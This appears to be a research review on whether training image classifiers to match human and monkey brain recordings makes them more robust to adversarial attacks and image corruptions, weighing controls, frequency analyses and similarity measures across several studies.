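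Shao and colleagues took responses from seven regions, most of them along the ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition. V1 and V2 come first and process low-level detail, V4 is intermediate, and the later regions are the lateral-occipital (LO), ventral-occipital (VO), posterior parahippocampal (PHC) and temporal-occipital (TO) areas.

The classifiers had to learn from many pictures that nobody had viewed in the scanner, so the researchers trained a separate ResNet-18 for each brain region to predict that region's response to any picture. They then froze these predictors and used their outputs as targets. The guided network, another ResNet-18, learned to classify 50 ImageNet categories while its penultimate layer was trained to match one region's predicted responses. It started from pretrained weights, so guidance adjusted existing features.

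The guided networks therefore matched other networks' predictions of brain activity. Those predictors learned from unperturbed photographs with an ordinary squared-error loss, so they could be vulnerable to perturbations that barely affect the brain.

Shao and colleagues compared the seven guided networks with four controls:

- One network had no neural head and learned only the categories.
- One matched the outputs of an untrained predictor with random weights. This tests whether any extra loss would help.
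- Two matched the predicted V1 or TO response to a different picture, chosen at random. These targets have the statistics of predicted brain activity but contain no information about the picture that the network is classifying.

Under PGD attacks, the four controls were about equally vulnerable, and all seven guided networks were more robust. The gains were similar for V1 and V2, larger for V4, larger still for LO, VO and PHC, and largest for TO. The order was the same under AutoAttack, two one-step attacks and DeepFool, and it was similar with recordings from three other people. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100.

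They also froze the hidden layers, removed both heads and trained a new network to generate captions from the hidden features. The models ranked in the same order of robustness when attacks targeted the captions, so guidance had changed the features and not just the readout.

### What the controls leave open

The controls are strong evidence against the idea that any extra loss would make features more robust. But none of them used an informative target from a source other than a brain. The random network's outputs depend on the picture, but the network is untrained, and the shuffled target can't be predicted from the picture. The features of another trained classifier might have helped as much as the brain recordings did.

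A later result makes this alternative more plausible. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* that the revised version of the earlier study reproduced the benefit, at least qualitatively, by giving networks only coarse geometric properties of human representations. If coarse geometry is enough, a network may mainly need to learn which pictures are similar to each other. Soft category labels also contain some of that information, although nobody in these studies tested them as a substitute.

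Differences in measurement noise might also explain the order of the regions. The TO recordings had the least noise, and the TO predictor was the most accurate, so a cleaner target may have produced the larger gain. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from TO's role in processing shape. TO is also a motion-sensitive region that researchers seldom study for object recognition, so it is a strange place for the gain to peak if the gain follows the hierarchy of object vision. Adding noise to the TO data until its predictor was only as accurate as the one for V1 would help to separate the two explanations.

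Guidance could also work simply by making the network's responses smoother. To test this, the researchers trained five unguided networks with different amounts of weight decay, which gave them a range of smoothness similar to that of the guided networks. They showed all the networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama with the texture of broccoli. Guided networks, particularly those matched to later regions, chose the shape more often than networks with weight decay, so guidance seems to change which cues a network uses.

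The guided networks also resisted adversarial examples made for the unguided network better than equally smooth networks did. This is weaker evidence of robustness, because such examples transfer best between networks with similar features. A network with different features could resist them and still be easy to attack directly.

### Does the gain come from coarse or fine detail?

Shao and colleagues (2026) examined whether guidance works by changing the scale of detail that a network relies on. A picture is a sum of wave patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles that fit across the picture. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout and high frequencies carry fine texture. Earlier work had found that people recognise objects mainly from a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per picture, called the "human channel".

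To find which frequencies each network relied on, the researchers attacked it and measured how the energy of the successful perturbations was spread across frequencies. Because the perturbations are limited in size, an attack should concentrate them at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. The researchers then compared each network's change in sensitivity, relative to the unguided network, with its gain in robustness. The table gives the rank correlations across the guided networks and the other controls.

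| Cycles per picture | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Networks became less robust when the researchers made them depend on the human channel, even though the correlation of 0.98 suggests that this channel is the explanation. The researchers replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions in which only the chosen band was intact. In the other bands, they scrambled the phase, which is the position of each wave. This destroys the shapes in those bands but leaves the amount of energy at every frequency unchanged.

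Networks trained to favour the human channel were less robust than the baseline, and replacing more pictures reduced their robustness further. Favouring the human channel and the lowest frequencies together also reduced robustness. Favouring low frequencies alone gave a modest gain or none. These networks' representations were also little or no closer to the brain's than the baseline's were.

In the reverse experiment, scrambling only the human channel during training reduced robustness, but scrambling only the lowest frequencies reduced it more. This also suggests that the shift in frequencies is mostly a side effect of guidance, though the low frequencies may contribute a little. The researchers note that frequency could still matter, because they changed the preference of the whole network through its training pictures, whereas neurons in the visual cortex each have their own preferred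 frequencies.

### Are the gains large enough for security?

In the 2024 study, Shao and colleagues plot each network's accuracy under attack as a share of its accuracy on clean pictures. This can mislead, because a network that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.5, while one that falls from 60% to 36% scores 0.6 even though it classifies fewer attacked pictures correctly. The follow-up uses accuracy itself, combined over perturbations from 1/255 to 7/255, and the later regions still do best. Both studies show the gains in graphs and discuss the order of the regions more than the size of the improvement.

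In the follow-up, the researchers trained more networks to favour low frequencies, this time with a recipe as close as possible to the one for the guided networks. The best of them was as robust as the network guided by LO, a gain the researchers describe as modest. LO had given a larger gain than V1, V2 or V4. So changing the training pictures, without using brain data, could roughly match the benefit of guidance from at least four of the seven regions.

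None of the 16 networks in the 2024 study (seven guided, four controls and five with weight decay) were adversarially trained. A direct test would compare guidance with adversarial training on the same network and the same 50 categories, and report robust accuracy at 4/255. Without that test, there is no evidence that guidance protects nearly as well as adversarial training.

Gradient masking alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The guided classifier is an ordinary ResNet-18 without added noise at test time, and AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, gave the same order of robustness. But none of these standard attacks was adapted to guided networks, and the follow-up measured robustness only with PGD. A modest gain against standard attacks isn't enough for security, since an attacker can design a new attack or use a slightly larger perturbation.

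### Matching three stages at once

In 2022, Dapello and colleagues reported that training a network to match recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream, improved its adversarial robustness. Jain and colleagues matched V1, V4 and IT at the same time, using CORnet-Z, a small image classifier with a layer for each area. Their data came from 166 neurons in V1, 88 recording sites in V4 and 168 recording sites in IT.

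They tested the network on 19 kinds of image corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, but not on adversarial attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial vulnerability.

The effect depended on how they measured the match:

| Matching method | Corruptions with a significant gain over no guidance | Effect of shuffling the brain data |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA, which maximises correlations | 0 of 19 | Much worse on all 19 |
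| InfoNCE, which picks out the matching response from others | 1 of 19 | No change |
| VICReg, which pulls matching representations together and keeps their dimensions varied and distinct | 4 of 19 | Significantly worse on 9 |

The detailed results show one gain for InfoNCE, while the abstract gives two. VICReg's four gains were for contrast, saturation, fog and frost.

The DCCA result shows why a shuffled control also needs an unguided baseline. Real recordings did far better than shuffled ones because the shuffled data had harmed the network, but they gave no significant improvement over using no recordings. With VICReg, real recordings did better than both shuffled recordings and no recordings for contrast, fog and frost, so the pairing of pictures with responses did help in those cases.

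The experiments don't show that matching three stages is better than matching one. Jain and colleagues compared the two only with DCCA, and found that matching all three areas gave no significant gains, while matching IT alone improved accuracy on pixelated and compressed images. Their network also classified only about 45% of normal CIFAR-100 images correctly. Matching might affect a deeper network with better features differently, as it may have done in Dapello and colleagues' network.

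### Are the neurons themselves robust?

Neural guidance relies on the assumption that brain responses are a robust target. In 2022, Guo and colleagues challenged this assumption by designing perturbations to disturb individual neurons in monkey IT cortex. They found these neurons no more robust than single units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons could be even more sensitive than measured, because the attacks may have missed worse perturbations.

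Lonnqvist and colleagues replied that the robustness of single neurons is weak evidence about perception as a whole. Recognition depends on many neurons together. Suppose a decision uses the average response of 100 neurons. An attack that moves one neuron's response by 1 and leaves the others unchanged moves the average by only 0.01. But an attack could also move every response by 0.1 in the same harmful direction, which would move the average ten times as far without changing any single response much.

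Both results can therefore be right. They suggest that a network might copy the responses of single neurons accurately without copying what makes perception stable, if that stability comes from how later stages combine those responses. Functional MRI avoids part of this problem because each measurement pools the activity of many neurons, but pooling also hides how the neurons work together.

### Are robust networks more like brains?

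If brain-like features are robust, adversarial training might also make a network more like a brain. The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare how two observers, each a network or a set of recorded neurons, place the same pictures between two categories. For cars and planes, they find the direction in each observer's representation that best separates the two categories and record where every picture falls along it. They then correlate these positions within each category. A high correlation among the cars means that both observers place largely the same cars closest to the planes.

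Noise in the recordings would lower this correlation. To correct for that, they split each observer's neurons or hidden features into halves and divide the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer. If halves from different observers correlate at 0.2 and halves from the same observer correlate at 0.5, the corrected value is 0.4.

They applied the method to recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object:

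| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks and the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks and the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is smaller than the typical variation among the standard networks, which was 0.05. Adversarial training clearly gave no improvement on this measure, but the difference is too small to conclude that the training makes networks less brain-like. The 0.69 is more informative because it suggests that adversarial training leads different networks to a similar solution, which differs from the monkeys'.

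Kong and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in 2022. They found that making networks more robust improved their match to monkey V1, including how well the networks predicted its responses. The two results concern different brain areas, and their measures capture different things. Predictivity usually means how well a weighted sum of network features reproduces a neuron's responses. Suppose a network has one feature identical to the neuron's response and another that separates the categories better. The weighted sum can predict the neuron perfectly by using the first feature. Decision variable correlation can still be low, because it follows the direction that best separates the categories, which depends mostly on the second feature.

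A third measure, representational similarity analysis, compares which pictures the network and the brain treat as alike. It calculates the distance between every pair of pictures in the network and in the brain, then correlates the two sets of distances. Unlike decision variable correlation, it includes differences unrelated to category. Shao and colleagues used it in the frequency study.

Applying any of these measures to unperturbed pictures doesn't show whether two systems would respond alike to a small perturbation. In the earlier two-number example, all three measures would treat x1 and 100 × x2 as identical.

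Hoak and colleagues looked for a link between brain similarity and robustness in 144 networks, using AutoAttack and a public set of benchmarks that compare networks with brains and human behaviour. Average similarity to neural recordings explained 9.4% of the variation in robust accuracy when perturbations were limited to 0.25/255, and a statistically insignificant 2.9% at 1/255. Similarity to human behaviour explained 5.7% at the smaller limit and practically none at the larger one. Both limits make the attacks very weak, and were chosen to keep the networks' scores spread out.

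Some individual benchmarks were better predictors. At 1/255, the neural benchmark most strongly linked to robustness was the one based on responses to natural textures in monkey V2, and networks that classified by shape instead of texture also tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues propose training networks to do well on such benchmarks. But they compared 105 benchmarks, so some of the strongest correlations may be partly due to chance. Their collection also included adversarially trained networks. Shared training could give these networks similar scores on a benchmark, even if what the benchmark measures doesn't make them robust.

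The neural benchmarks based on functional MRI usually had the most negative correlations with robust accuracy, even though Shao and colleagues improved robustness by training on such data. Both findings can be true because existing networks differ in architecture, size and training data, all of which can affect both the benchmark score and robust accuracy, whereas the guidance experiments changed only the training target.
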